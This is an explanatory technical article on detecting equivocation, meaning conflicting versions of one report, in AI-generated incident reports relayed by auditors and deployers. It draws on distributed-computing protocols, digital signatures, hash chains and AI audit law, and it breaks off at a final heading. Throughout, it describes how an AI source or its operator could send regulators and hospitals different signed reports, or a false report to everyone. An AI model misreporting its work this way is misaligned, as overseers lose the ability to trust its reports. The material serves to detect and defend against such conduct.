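# Detecting equivocation in AI-generated reports relayed through auditors and deployers

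## How one report can reach its readers in different versions

In distributed computing, the study of machines that cooperate by exchanging messages, equivocation means giving different parties conflicting versions of the same statement. The same can happen with a report that an AI system issues about its own work. Most people who rely on such a report get it from an auditor or from a company that has built the system into a product, so they don't see how their copy reached them. This raises the questions of whether readers can verify that they all received the same report and, if they didn't, whether they can work out who is to blame.

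The source is the AI system together with the operator who holds the secret key for signing its reports. A relay is an auditor, deployer or other intermediary that passes a report on, and a recipient is a party that reads the relayed report and relies on it.

### Incident report number 17

Suppose an AI system checks prescriptions in a hospital and issues a monthly incident report. It sends report number 17 to two auditors and to the deployer, the company that runs the system for the hospital. The first auditor forwards the report to a regulator, the second to an insurer, and the deployer to the hospital. The regulator's copy lists no failures, the hospital's copy lists three, and the insurer has not yet received a copy.

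Both copies name the same issuer and carry the same number. The issuer and number together identify the report, so the differing texts conflict. If the regulator's copy carried the number 16, both texts could be right about different months. Any of four sequences of events could have produced the mismatch.

| Cause | What the source issued | What happened on the way |
|---|---|---|
| The source issued two versions | "No failures" to the first auditor, "three failures" to the deployer | Both relays forwarded what they received |
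| A relay altered the report | "Three failures" to everyone | The first auditor changed the text |
| A relay withheld or delayed the report | "No failures" to everyone, then a correction to "three failures" | The first auditor did not forward the correction |
| Several parties colluded | "No failures" to the first auditor, by agreement with it, and "three failures" to the deployer | The first auditor assures the regulator that everyone received "no failures" |

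Alteration can also wrongly implicate the source, which may have issued "no failures" to everyone before the deployer changed the hospital's copy. Withholding requires no forgery, because the regulator's copy is genuine but out of date. In simple double-issuing, an honest auditor could show the regulator what it received and from whom, whereas in collusion the auditor lies when the regulator asks.

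The regulator holds one message from the first auditor, with the number 17 and the words "no failures". It would hold the same message under any of the four causes, and also if nothing had gone wrong and every other recipient had read "no failures" too. A test that uses only the regulator's copy must therefore return the same answer in all five cases. The hospital has the same problem with its copy, which reads "three failures". Clement, Junqueira and colleagues (2012) use this principle in their proofs in *On the (Limited) Power of Non-Equivocation*, where they call it the locality axiom. Under this axiom, groups of parties that start in the same state and receive the same messages behave identically, whatever happens in the rest of the system.

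### Where the problem and the word come from

The problem is decades older than AI reports. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) gave it the name computer scientists use. An earlier paper had introduced the problem, and Lamport later recalled that the new name was the main reason for writing the second one, because he thought a story would bring the problem the attention it deserved. In the story, a commanding general sends an order to his lieutenants, and some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors. A solution must ensure that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order and that, if the commander is loyal, they obey the order he sent.

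Lamport and colleagues compare two scenes. In one, a loyal commander orders an attack, and the second lieutenant, a traitor, tells the first that his own order was to retreat. In the other, the commander is the traitor and did send the two lieutenants different orders. The first lieutenant sees the same thing both times: an order to attack, and a colleague who reports an order to retreat. So a conversation between recipients does not settle the matter by itself. If the regulator rings the hospital and hears that its copy lists three failures, the regulator learns that something is wrong, but it cannot tell from the hospital's word alone whether the source, a relay or the hospital is lying. (With unsigned messages, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if they make up more than two-thirds of the total.)

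The term "equivocation" came 25 years later. Clement and colleagues credit it to *Attested Append-Only Memory* (Chun, Maniatis and colleagues, 2007), which used it for a faulty machine's ability to send conflicting statements to different clients or servers. In one of its examples, two clients share a storage server. Before each operation, a client downloads the server's record of past operations, checks the signatures and checks that none of its own operations is missing. Client A performs an operation, then client B does, then A performs another. When B returns, the server sends the record without A's second operation. B's checks all pass, because every signature is genuine and B's own operations are all there, so B continues from a history that no longer matches A's. Chun and colleagues point out that the two clients cannot discover the split unless they compare the records they received,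 and a regulator holding the uncorrected version of report 17 is in the same position as B.

### Authenticity, integrity, consistency and truth

When people call a report "verified", they may mean that it came from its stated issuer (authenticity), that nobody has changed the text since it was issued (integrity), that all recipients hold the same version (consistency), or that the text matches what happened in the hospital (truth).

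With the right tools, the regulator can check on its own whether its copy of a report is authentic and intact. It cannot establish from that copy alone whether the report is consistent with the copies others received. If the source issued two conflicting versions of report 17, both copies would be authentic and intact.

Clement and colleagues put the requirement in one line. Each message from a party *p* carries a number *k*, and valid*ₚ*(*k*, *m*) is true when *p* produced the message *m* with the number *k* and *k* validates it. A system rules out equivocation if

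valid*ₚ*(*k*, *m*) and valid*ₚ*(*k*, *m′*) together imply *m* = *m′*.

If *k* is 17 and *p* is the source, the condition allows only one valid report number 17, but it does not restrict what *m* contains. If the source writes "no failures" after a month with three failures, and every relay forwards the text faithfully, the regulator, the insurer and the hospital all receive identical copies of a false report. Chun and colleagues accept this limit for the device they propose, which holds a machine to one answer per question even when that answer is wrong and nobody can detect the error. Lamport and colleagues wanted to stop a few traitors from making the loyal generals adopt a bad plan, but did not try to define a bad plan.

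If two copies of a report conflict, at least one is false. A recipient who compares the figures for the same month and finds "no failures" in one copy and "three failures" in another knows this without visiting the hospital. A consistency check is therefore useful even to a reader who cares only about truth, although it cannot catch a source that tells everyone the same lie.

### Hashes, signatures and faulty parties

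A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length string called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit hash. Chun and colleagues make the standard assumptions about such functions: nobody can feasibly find a file given only its hash, and nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same hash. The regulator and the hospital could therefore compare hashes instead of long documents. If the hashes match, the files are, for practical purposes, identical. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because changing a date format alters the hash as much as changing a failure count.

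A digital signature ties a file to the holder of a private key. The signer keeps that key secret and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature. The check fails if the text has changed since signing, and forging a signature without the private key is infeasible. Because everyone who runs the check gets the same result, the hospital can hand its signed copy to the regulator, who need not take the hospital's word for where it came from. Clement and colleagues call this transferable authentication and contrast it with arrays of message authentication codes, which rely on keys shared between pairs of parties. With those codes, one party may be able to confirm a message that the next party cannot. If the source signs report 17, checking the signature would expose an auditor who altered the text, but not a source that signed two versions.

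A method's guarantee holds as long as at most *f* of the *n* parties are faulty, where *f* is the method's fault limit. A party with a crash fault just stops. A Byzantine party, named after the Byzantine generals problem, may deviate from the protocol in any way, which includes lying, staying silent and conspiring with others. Report 17 involves seven parties: the source, three relays and three recipients. If *f* is 1, the source may issue two versions or an auditor may alter or withhold the report, but collusion is impossible because it takes at least two faulty parties.

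The fault limit is an assumption that needs justifying. Chun and colleagues distinguish a machine that an attacker has compromised without its well-meaning owner's knowledge from a machine whose owner orders the misbehaviour. They argue that whether a designer can justify a given fault limit depends on whether one organisation runs all the machines or several do. They are writing about servers, but the distinction applies by analogy to AI reports. A model might misreport against its operator's wishes, or the operator might want two versions in circulation. An auditor paid by that operator is also less convincing as an independent party than its inclusion in the count of *n* suggests.

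Detecting a withheld report also depends on assumptions about timing. Lamport and colleagues assume that a receiver can detect the absence of a message. Clement and colleagues let messages take arbitrarily long, so under their assumptions the insurer can never conclude from silence that the second auditor is holding report 17 back. In practice, a contract or statute has to set a deadline after which the insurer can treat the report as missing.

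### Outside audits and the copies they create

Relayed reports about AI are becoming routine because of outside audits. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that users, insurers, investors and policymakers need to check the safety claims of leading AI developers, but that much of the evidence is rightly confidential and takes an expert to interpret. They propose that independent auditors examine it and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. Illinois became the first state to require independent third-party audits of frontier developers when its governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Nationally, six companies have signed a four-point White House accord, which Duball describes as part of a self-regulatory approach in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety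 commitments*. The companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, but the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

None of these arrangements lets recipients confirm that they hold the same version. None specifically addresses reports that an AI system issues by itself, though such a report could go through the same channels. The accord is the least detailed of them. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* covers the hiring of auditors, internal controls and a review by an independent board committee, but not who will receive an auditor's findings.

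Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full audit report to boards, executives and in some cases regulators, and a summary or redacted copy to everyone else. Findings would lapse once their assumptions stopped holding, so the number of versions would also grow over time. The proposal allows for AI-powered summaries of material too sensitive to share directly, which would make machine-written text part of the audit itself. Its principle for communicating results calls for a standard report structure but includes no way for someone holding a short version to confirm that it derives from the full one.

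The Illinois law is the most specific about who sends what to whom. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor writes a yearly report, starting in 2028, and the developer delivers it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website and send a redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and to the attorney general. The audited company therefore relays its own audit, and it also makes the redactions, within limits the Act sets. It must keep the unredacted text, and describe and justify the redactions as far as confidentiality permits. The Act does not require a hash, a shared record of versions or a comparison of copies. It exempts the unredacted report from freedom-of-information requests but does not list the redacted copy as exempt, so a reader could perhaps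 request the agency's copy and compare it with the one on the website.

That route isn't available for incident reports, the closest legal equivalent to report 17, because the Act exempts them entirely from such requests. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the agency and the attorney general within 72 hours of having reasonable grounds to believe that one occurred, and may file an amended report later. Either office may then share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. One office could easily receive the original report and another the amended one, even if nobody lied.

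The Act requires the lead auditor's signature on an audit report, certifying the results, but no other mark of origin. The signature need not be digital, and a scanned handwritten one would look equally valid on two different texts.

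## What a signature proves, and why two signed reports can conflict

A digital signature, unlike a scanned one, depends on every byte of the text it covers. The source needs to know exactly which bytes those are before it signs report 17, and the regulator needs to know before it checks the signature.

### Signing and checking report 17

Suppose the source stores the report as a record of the issuer, month, report number, version and number of failures. One program might write the month first and another might add spaces. The two files would then have different hashes even though they mean the same thing. A canonical encoding prevents this with rules that allow only one way to write each record.

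Toraman (2026), in *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*, sets out such rules in unusual detail. The receipts are signed records of single actions by an AI agent, such as booking a flight or moving money. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. It is one person's proposal and not a standard. Toraman wrote the rules for actions, not incident reports, but the same steps would work for report 17:

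1. The source writes the record in canonical form, with the fields in a fixed order, no optional spaces and only whole numbers.
2. It computes the SHA-256 hash of that text, which is 32 bytes long.
3. It puts a fixed 21-byte label in front of the hash and signs the resulting 53 bytes with its private key. The label marks the kind of document, so nobody can reuse the signature on another kind.
4. The regulator encodes the received record again and rejects it if the result differs from what arrived. It then recomputes the hash and checks the signature with the source's public key.

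If an auditor has changed "three failures" to "no failures", the hash changes and step 4 fails. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2025) proves this for a similar scheme, meant for audit records of AI in areas such as clinical trials and finance. To get a false record past the check, an attacker would have to forge a signature or find two inputs with the same hash. The proof requires that different records always have different encodings. If the encoding left out the number of failures, one signature would be valid for both versions of report 17.

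Gaps in the rules for reading and checking signed reports can lead two recipients to different results. In JSON, the data format that Toraman uses, a source could enter the field "failures" twice, once with 0 and once with 3. Some programs keep the first value and others the last, so the regulator and the hospital could hold identical files with identical signatures and read different numbers. Toraman requires checking software to reject any record with a repeated field. The draft also fixes the equation for checking a signature. The specification of Ed25519, its signature method, permits two equations, and one accepts some signatures that the other rejects. Without a fixed choice, the hospital's software could accept a report that the regulator's software rejects.

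Relaying a report can invalidate its signature even if the wording stays the same. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) tested several ways of authenticating image receipts for AI agents' actions. An Ed25519 signature passed all 25 trials on the untouched file and none after compression, resizing, cropping or a screenshot. By the same logic, an auditor who pastes report 17 into its own PDF has to attach the original file so that the regulator can check the signature.

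Step 4 also assumes that the regulator has the right public key. If the regulator's only copy comes from the auditor, the auditor could supply its own key and sign any report it wanted. A source could also give the regulator and the hospital different keys, sign each version with the matching key, and later disown either one. Toraman leaves the link between agents and keys to a separate list, and without that list a valid signature identifies only a key. All recipients would need the same list.

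### Two texts with valid signatures

The source could sign two records numbered 17, one reporting "no failures" for the first auditor and the other reporting "three failures" for the deployer. If each relay forwards its file unchanged, step 4 succeeds for both the regulator and the hospital, and neither sees anything wrong.

The definitions that Clement and colleagues use show why. If *σ* is a signature on a message *m*, then even for a faulty signer

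verify(*m*, *σ*) and verify(*m′*, *σ*) together imply *m* = *m′*.

One signature cannot fit two texts. The condition for ruling out equivocation is stricter, because it allows only one text per report number. A source that signs two different texts as report number 17 meets the signature requirement, since each text has its own signature, but violates this stricter condition.

### What makes two signed texts a conflict

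The regulator and the hospital can accuse the source only if both texts are identified as the same report. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026), which concerns AI agents that pass budgets to one another, treats reusing a record's identifier with different contents as equivocation, while repeating the record exactly has no effect. For such a rule to apply to report 17, the source has to sign the issuer, number, version and time along with the text.

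The number is meaningful only in combination with the issuer. Toraman notes that each issuer of receipts picks its own identifiers, so a match between identifiers from different issuers establishes nothing.

Without a number, the source could say that the texts were two different reports, perhaps about different wards. A number that the source chooses freely helps little, because the source can call one text 17 and the other 18. Alimoğlu (2026), in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification*, describes this problem for records of AI workflows, which are sequences of calls to models and other tools. There, the identifier is a hash of the workflow, the step and the input, and a public ledger accepts only one record per identifier from each recorder. But nobody confirms the workflow and step that the recorder states, so the recorder can describe one run in two ways and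 file two outputs. Closing this gap would require a signature from the party that ordered the work. A hospital's contract could have a similar effect by requiring exactly one report a month and deriving the number from the month, so that two texts about the same month would have to carry the same number.

Two signed reports can differ because one legitimately corrects the other, as with the amended incident reports that the Illinois law allows. A signed version number distinguishes a correction, marked report 17 version 2, from a conflict, in which two different texts are both marked report 17 version 1. But a regulator who holds only version 1 cannot learn from its version number that version 2 exists.

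The time commits the source to a date of issue, which is useful if a contract sets a deadline. However, the signer picks the time, and Toraman warns that nothing in a receipt lets anyone check it. The time should therefore not be used to identify the report. If it were, the source could avoid a conflict by dating the second text one second later.

An AI source may also sign two versions by accident because, as Alimoğlu notes, the same input can produce different outputs on different runs. If the model rewrites report 17 for each relay that requests it, the operator may sign two texts that nobody meant to differ. Comparing the meaning of the texts instead of their hashes is a poor solution. In Alimoğlu's tests, a fixed similarity threshold accepted 44 of 45 pairs of honest answers to the same question and rejected 104 of 105 pairs of answers to different questions. But it also accepted fabricated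 answers to the same question in 27 of 29 trials. A report that says "no failures" instead of "three failures" could well be similar enough to pass.

Writing the report once and sending everyone the same file is safer. Signing software can help if it records the hash signed under each number and blocks signing a different hash under the same number. Honest members of a swarm follow this rule in *Governed Caste Reassignment in Heterogeneous Swarms* (2026). For a report's source, the check prevents only accidental conflicts, because a dishonest operator can switch it off.

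### Why a message authentication code isn't enough

A message authentication code (MAC) is a tag that the sender computes from a message and a secret key shared with the recipient. In Kodathala's system, a gateway decides what an AI agent may do and uses a MAC to confirm which user sent a message. The gateway recomputes the tag with the same key and compares it with the tag it received.

The gateway can trust a valid tag because it knows that it did not write the message itself, but the tag cannot prove to anyone else who wrote it, because whoever can check a tag can also produce one. If the source used a MAC for report 17 and the regulator showed its copy to the hospital, the hospital could not tell whether the source or the regulator had written the text, even if it had the key. The source could deny both versions, and comparing them would prove nothing against it. Kodathala accepts this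 as a trade-off, which seems reasonable for a gateway that checks messages for its own use, but a report that passes through relays needs a signature.

### How a source can keep two hash chains

Signing each report separately does not reveal that one is missing. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes an attacker who removes a record from the middle of a series. Every remaining signature still verifies. The remedy is to have each signed record include a hash of the one before it, which links the records into a hash chain. Kao computes the links as

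*ℓⱼ* = *H*(*ℓⱼ₋₁* ‖ *evⱼ*),

where *H* is the hash function, *evⱼ* is record number *j*, ‖ means joining end to end, and *ℓ₀* is a string of zeros. If a relay drops report 16, the hash inside report 17 no longer matches the report before it. Dropping the newest record leaves no such mismatch, so a relay can still hold back a correction that comes at the end of the chain.

A source that wants to equivocate can keep two chains that share reports 1 to 16. Report 17 is "no failures" in the regulator's chain and "three failures" in the hospital's, and every link and signature in both chains is valid. The source must then keep the chains separate, because each reader's report 18 must include the hash of the report 17 that reader received. If the source sends both readers the same report 18, the hash will not match for at least one of them. A chain therefore makes equivocation harder, and it lets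 the regulator and the hospital check whether their entire histories match by comparing a single hash.

Kao proves that nobody can feasibly find two different histories that end in the same hash, and calls this property "non-equivocation". The name is misleading for relayed reports, because the theorem does not rule out a source having two chains with different final hashes.

Toraman states that the chain of receipts does not by itself detect equivocation. The draft's checks catch two receipts with the same sequence number only when somebody presents both branches together. The checks also require the complete chain from the first receipt, so a regulator who holds only report 17 cannot run them.

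Toraman wrote in the first version of the draft that registering a receipt with a transparency service, which keeps a log that others can inspect, provides non-equivocation, but withdrew that claim in the August 2026 revision. Registration proves that the receipt is in the log as the service showed it to one party. To learn whether the service showed someone else a different log, somebody has to monitor the log and check that its successive states are consistent.

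### Why signatures do not guarantee agreement

The recipients could try to protect themselves by showing each other their signed copies before accepting a report. Clement and colleagues prove that this cannot always work. They study reliable broadcast, in which one sender gives a message to a group of *n* parties, up to *f* of them Byzantine. An honest sender must accept its own message, and the others may accept only what it sent. If any honest party accepts a message, every honest party must eventually accept the same one. If the sender is faulty, the protocol need not finish.

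Their Claim 3.2 is that no protocol can achieve this when *n* ≤ 3*f* if messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive and a faulty sender can equivocate, even if every message is signed. The smallest case has three parties, one of which may be faulty. The research blog Decentralized Thoughts gives the proof for this case, and the proof applies to report 17 if the relays are left out and the source writes directly to the regulator and the hospital.

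Suppose that a working protocol exists, and consider three runs of it.

- **Run 1.** The source is honest and signs "no failures". The hospital's system crashes at the start and sends nothing. Since the protocol has to cope with one faulty party, the regulator accepts "no failures" by some time *t* without hearing from the hospital.
- **Run 2.** The source is honest and signs "three failures". This time the regulator's system crashes at the start, and the hospital accepts "three failures" by some time *t′*.
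- **Run 3.** The regulator and the hospital are honest and the source is faulty. It treats the regulator exactly as in run 1 and the hospital exactly as in run 2. Messages between the regulator and the hospital arrive only after both *t* and *t′*.

Up to time *t*, the regulator sees the same things in run 3 as in run 1, so it accepts "no failures". The hospital sees the same things as in run 2, so it accepts "three failures". Two honest parties have accepted different reports, which the protocol was supposed to prevent, so no such protocol exists. For larger groups, Clement and colleagues use the same argument with three sets of *f* parties each.

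The argument depends on the assumption that messages between the two honest recipients can be delayed without limit. Every signature in run 3 is genuine, and either recipient could expose the source by forwarding its copy, but the copy arrives too late. If the regulator knew that a message from a working hospital always arrives within a day, it could wait a day and, if it heard nothing, conclude that the hospital had crashed. Without a limit, it cannot tell a crashed hospital from a slow connection. It also cannot wait until the hospital answers, because in run 1 the hospital never does.

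When message delays are unlimited, reliable broadcast needs *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1 whether or not messages are signed. Clement and colleagues also show that combining signatures with a mechanism that prevents double-issuing reduces the number of honest parties required. The seven parties to report 17 could tolerate two faulty ones, but only if all seven took part and every pair could exchange messages. Current audit arrangements do not provide for this.

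This matters more when a recipient has to act quickly. Someone who receives a monthly report can probably wait a few days for the other recipients to reply, and a contract could require those replies. A hospital that has to decide within minutes whether to switch a system off is much closer to the situation in the proof.

### Two signed copies as evidence

Claim 3.2 concerns what the recipients accept before their messages arrive. Once the hospital's copy reaches the regulator, the regulator has two different texts with the same issuer, number and version, each with a valid signature. Anyone with the source's public key can verify this, including an insurer or a court that trusts neither the regulator nor the hospital.

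*Governed Caste Reassignment in Heterogeneous Swarms* contains a proof of this for members of a swarm, and *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) contains one for AI agents that delegate tasks to each other. Both proofs rely on an honest party never signing two different texts for the same position. If two such texts have valid signatures, either the signer broke this rule or someone did something infeasible, such as forging a signature. The same argument applies to reports if the source has committed to signing only one text per number and version. A dishonest auditor then cannot frame an honest source by inventing a second text.

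Signed copies expose alteration and also help identify other causes of a mismatch. If the first auditor colludes with the source, it can assure the regulator that everyone received "no failures", but the hospital's signed copy contradicts that claim. If the auditor held back a correction, the two copies carry different version numbers, which suggests a missing update instead of a conflict.

The evidence shows that one key signed both texts, but it doesn't show why. Someone who stole the source's private key could produce the same pair, and so could a model that accidentally wrote the report twice. Toraman's August revision replaces "non-repudiable" with "signature-verifiable". The older term suggests that the signer could never deny a record.

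Someone also has to bring the two copies together. In the delegation setting, the user who ordered a task receives both results and forwards them to an auditor. No reader of Report 17 receives both copies, because the regulator has one signed copy and the hospital has the other.

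## How recipients can agree by exchanging messages

The regulator and the hospital can agree on one version of report 17 by exchanging messages. A broadcast protocol specifies what each party sends, to whom, and how many matching messages it needs before it permanently accepts, or "delivers", a version. Computer scientists designed these protocols for networks of machines, but the proofs behind them hold for any message, so they should also apply to AI reports when the recipients meet the proofs' assumptions.

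The simplest case has no relays. The *n* = 4 parties are the source, the regulator, the insurer and the hospital. They can all contact one another directly, at most *f* = 1 of them is faulty, and each knows who the others are. Real audit arrangements may not meet this last condition, since a regulator may not know which insurers rely on the same report.

### Reliable and consistent broadcast

Reliable broadcast, the goal in the impossibility proof for signatures, has three requirements. Validity means that all honest recipients eventually deliver what an honest source issued. Agreement means that if one honest recipient delivers a version, all of them eventually deliver the same one. Integrity means that an honest recipient delivers at most one version, and never one that an honest source did not issue. Decentralized Thoughts (2020) has a separate requirement, totality, that if one honest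 recipient delivers a version, all of them eventually deliver one. *Secure and Efficient Asynchronous Broadcast Protocols* (Cachin, Kursawe and colleagues, 2001) also describes a weaker goal, consistent broadcast, which requires agreement only among the honest recipients that deliver a version. The hospital might deliver "three failures" while the regulator and the insurer deliver nothing, but the regulator could not deliver "no failures".

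With signatures, consistent broadcast is simple. In the protocol given in *BFT Broadcast*, a set of online notes, the source signs the report and sends it to everyone. Each party then signs a vote for the first version it receives and sends that vote to everyone. A party delivers a version once it has votes for that version from *n* − *f* parties, which here means three of the four.

Two versions cannot both collect three votes from the four parties, because any two groups of three share at least two members. At most one of those shared members is faulty, so at least one is honest and votes only once.

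A faulty source can still cause some recipients to deliver a report while others deliver nothing. Suppose it sends "no failures" to the regulator and "three failures" to the hospital and the insurer, who both vote for what they received. The source then sends its own vote for "three failures" to the hospital alone. The hospital has three votes and delivers, while the insurer has only two and cannot. Adding one more step fixes this and gives reliable broadcast. Before delivering, the hospital forwards its three signed votes to everyone, which allows the other recipients to deliver too.

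Those votes remain useful afterwards because, as Cachin and colleagues point out, a party can hand such a proof of delivery to someone else as a single piece of information. To rely on the hospital's three votes, a court would need the four public keys and would have to assume that at most one of the four parties is faulty.

### Agreement without signatures

Lamport and colleagues solve the problem without any signatures when *n* > 3*f*. They assume that every message arrives, that the receiver knows who sent it and that the receiver notices if a message is missing. With four parties and one fault, their protocol works as follows:

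1. The source sends each recipient a version of report 17.
2. Each recipient tells the other two which version it received.
3. Each recipient now has three versions, one from the source and two at second hand, and accepts the majority version. If there is no majority, it uses a default fixed in advance, such as "no valid report".

Suppose the source honestly sends "three failures" to everyone, and the insurer falsely tells the regulator that its copy reads "no failures". The regulator counts two against one and accepts "three failures". Now suppose the source is faulty and sends "no failures" to the regulator and "three failures" to the other two. All three recipients are then honest, so they count the same three versions and accept "three failures", which means the regulator has to give up the version it received directly from the source.

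If *f* is larger than 1, a faulty recipient can tell the others different things in step 2 and have other faulty recipients back it up. Each recipient therefore passes on its version by acting as the source in a new run of the protocol for *f* − 1 faults. This takes *f* + 1 rounds, and the number of messages grows quickly, from 9 for four parties with one fault to 3,609 for ten parties with three faults.

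No protocol using unsigned messages can guarantee agreement among 3*f* or fewer parties if *f* of them may be traitors. Lamport and colleagues prove this by having each of three parties simulate up to *f* members of a larger group. A protocol that worked for the larger group would then solve the three-party case with one traitor, which is impossible. The same limit applies to approximate agreement. Generals who only need to attack within ten minutes of each other still need more than two-thirds of their number to be loyal.

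*On the Price of Equivocation in Byzantine Agreement* (Jaffe, Moscibroda and Sen, 2012) traces this high requirement to equivocation. If the parties share a channel on which everyone hears the same thing, *n* > 2*f* is enough. The Illinois law makes developers publish their redacted audits on a public website, but this doesn't guarantee such a channel, because a web server can show different pages to different visitors. Lamport and colleagues warn of a similar problem in computer hardware. Even if several processors read a value from the same wire, a faulty device can send a signal so weak that some read it as 0 and others as 1.

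### Signatures with a deadline

Dolev and Strong (1982), in *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement*, use signatures and fixed rounds to reach agreement despite any number of faulty parties. Every message between honest parties must arrive within the round it was sent in. For report 17, each round lasts a day.

A simple protocol shows why agreement is difficult. On Monday, the source signs the report and sends it to the recipients. On Tuesday, they forward what they received to each other. On Tuesday night, each recipient accepts the report if it has seen exactly one signed version. If it has seen none or more than one, it records the source as faulty. If the source sends two versions on Monday, every recipient has both by Tuesday night, and they all agree that the source is faulty.

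But the source can delay sending a conflicting report. Suppose it sends everyone "no failures" on Monday, then sends "three failures" to the hospital alone late on Tuesday. The hospital has seen both versions and records the source as faulty. The regulator and the insurer have seen only "no failures" and accept it, because the hospital has no time left to warn them.

Dolev and Strong close this gap by counting a version that arrives in round *r* only if *r* different parties have signed it, beginning with the source. A recipient that accepts a version adds its own signature and forwards the signed version to everyone in the next round. The hospital therefore ignores the late "three failures" version, which arrives in round 2 with only one signature. If the insurer had also signed that version, it would have counted. But the source is the only faulty party, so the insurer is honest and would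 have sent the version to the regulator as well.

The same reasoning works for any *f*. A version that arrives in the last round, round *f* + 1, needs *f* + 1 signatures. At least one of them belongs to an honest party, who received the version in an earlier round and sent it to everyone. Suppose *f* = 2 and the source colludes with the insurer. They can sign "three failures" in advance and hold it until Wednesday, but a version that arrives then needs three signatures and they can produce only two.

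The late text doesn't count towards what the recipients accept, but the hospital should keep it because the two texts together are evidence against the source.

A recipient forwards at most two versions, because two are enough to show everyone that the source is faulty. This keeps the number of messages to O(*n*²), meaning that it grows no faster than a constant times *n*². Together, the messages contain O(*n*²*f*) signatures, since each message can carry a long chain of them (Decentralized Thoughts, 2019). Dolev and Strong also give a version in which most parties write only to *f* + 1 chosen intermediaries. It needs only O(*nf*) messages but takes one extra round. In their later journal article, they achieve the same bound without the extra round.

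A protocol that has to handle every case needs at least *f* + 1 rounds when *n* > *f* + 1. Dolev and Strong prove that this holds even if faulty parties never lie and only fail to pass messages on. Relays can therefore force the recipients to wait just by withholding a report.

The time rule also makes it hard for anyone who was absent to verify the outcome because, as Decentralized Thoughts explains, a party cannot prove afterwards when it received a message. A court that reads the file a year later can see the chain of signatures but not when it arrived, so it has to ask the participants what they decided. If half or more of them may be faulty, the court cannot establish the decision from their answers.

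The tolerance for any number of faults applies when one source issues one report. If several auditors each start with their own finding and must agree on one, signatures and fixed rounds suffice only for *f* < *n*/2, according to Abraham, Devadas and colleagues (2017) in *Efficient Synchronous Byzantine Consensus*. *On the Composition of Authenticated Byzantine Agreement* proves that, without unique identifiers for each run, signed protocols sharing one set of keys cannot tolerate a third or more faulty parties, even when only two run in parallel. To avoid this problem, every signature can cover the report number, so that nobody can pass off a signature on report 17 as one on report 18.

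### Echo and ready messages

Gabriel Bracha's protocol, from *Asynchronous byzantine agreement protocols* (1987), needs neither signatures nor deadlines. Messages may take arbitrarily long, and each party only has to be sure who sent a message that reaches it directly. The protocol requires *n* > 3*f*, and Decentralized Thoughts sets out its rules for each party, including the source:

1. Echo the first version received from the source to everyone, and never echo another.
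2. After *n* − *f* echoes of the same version, send everyone a "ready" message for it.
3. After *f* + 1 ready messages for the same version, send a ready message for it too, if none has gone out yet.
4. After *n* − *f* ready messages for the same version, deliver it.

With four parties and one fault, the thresholds are three echoes to become ready, two ready messages to join in, and three to deliver.

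Suppose again that the source sends "no failures" to the regulator and "three failures" to the hospital and the insurer. The honest parties send one echo for "no failures" and two for "three failures". If the source then sends nothing more, neither version reaches three echoes, so nobody delivers anything.

The source might instead send an echo of "three failures" to the hospital alone. The hospital then has three echoes and sends out a ready message. If the source stops there, the other recipients have only one ready message each, which isn't enough for them to send their own. If the source also sends a ready message to the insurer, the insurer has two and sends out its own. The regulator then has ready messages from the hospital and the insurer, so it sends one too. All three recipients now have three ready messages and deliver "three failures", although the regulator itself had received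 "no failures".

The source cannot also get "no failures" delivered, because each version would need three echoes and some honest party would have to echo both. Once one honest recipient has delivered a version, every other honest recipient eventually delivers it too. The first recipient saw three ready messages, at least two of them from honest parties. Honest parties send their ready messages to everyone, so every other honest party eventually receives two and sends its own, which brings the total to three. A party needs two ready messages before sending its own in response, because otherwise a single faulty party could start the process alone.

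In Bracha's protocol, the recipients may wait forever if the source is faulty, because they cannot tell a silent source from a slow connection. The protocol with daily rounds always ends on a known day. Bracha's protocol also gives the recipients no evidence to show a court, because an unsigned echo convinces only the party that received it directly.

The overhead is manageable for small groups. *Equivocation-resistant multiparty digital signature for quantum networks* (Grasselli, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses Bracha's protocol among receivers to fix a weakness in an earlier signature scheme, which let dishonest receivers pass on altered documents and let a sender who colluded with them later deny a genuine signature. In a field test on a network in Rome, five parties handled 13 signatures a second on one-megabit documents, far more than monthly incident reports would require.

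| Protocol | Signatures | Timing | Fault limit | Rounds | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamport and colleagues, unsigned | No | Known limit on delays | *n* > 3*f* | *f* + 1 | Exponential in *f* |
| Dolev and Strong | Yes | Known limit on delays | *f* < *n* | *f* + 1 | O(*n*²) |
| Bracha | No | No limit on delays | *n* > 3*f* | 3 if the source is honest | O(*n*²) |
| Signed votes with forwarding | Yes | No limit on delays | *n* > 3*f* | 2 if the source is honest | O(*n*²) |

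For ten parties and three faults, Bracha's protocol takes 189 messages, while the older unsigned protocol takes 3,609. Signatures allow a protocol to tolerate more faults only when message delays have a known limit. If they don't, even signed protocols need *n* > 3*f*, as the earlier proof with three runs shows for the smallest case. Trusted hardware can lower the number of honest parties needed.

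### When messages must pass through relays

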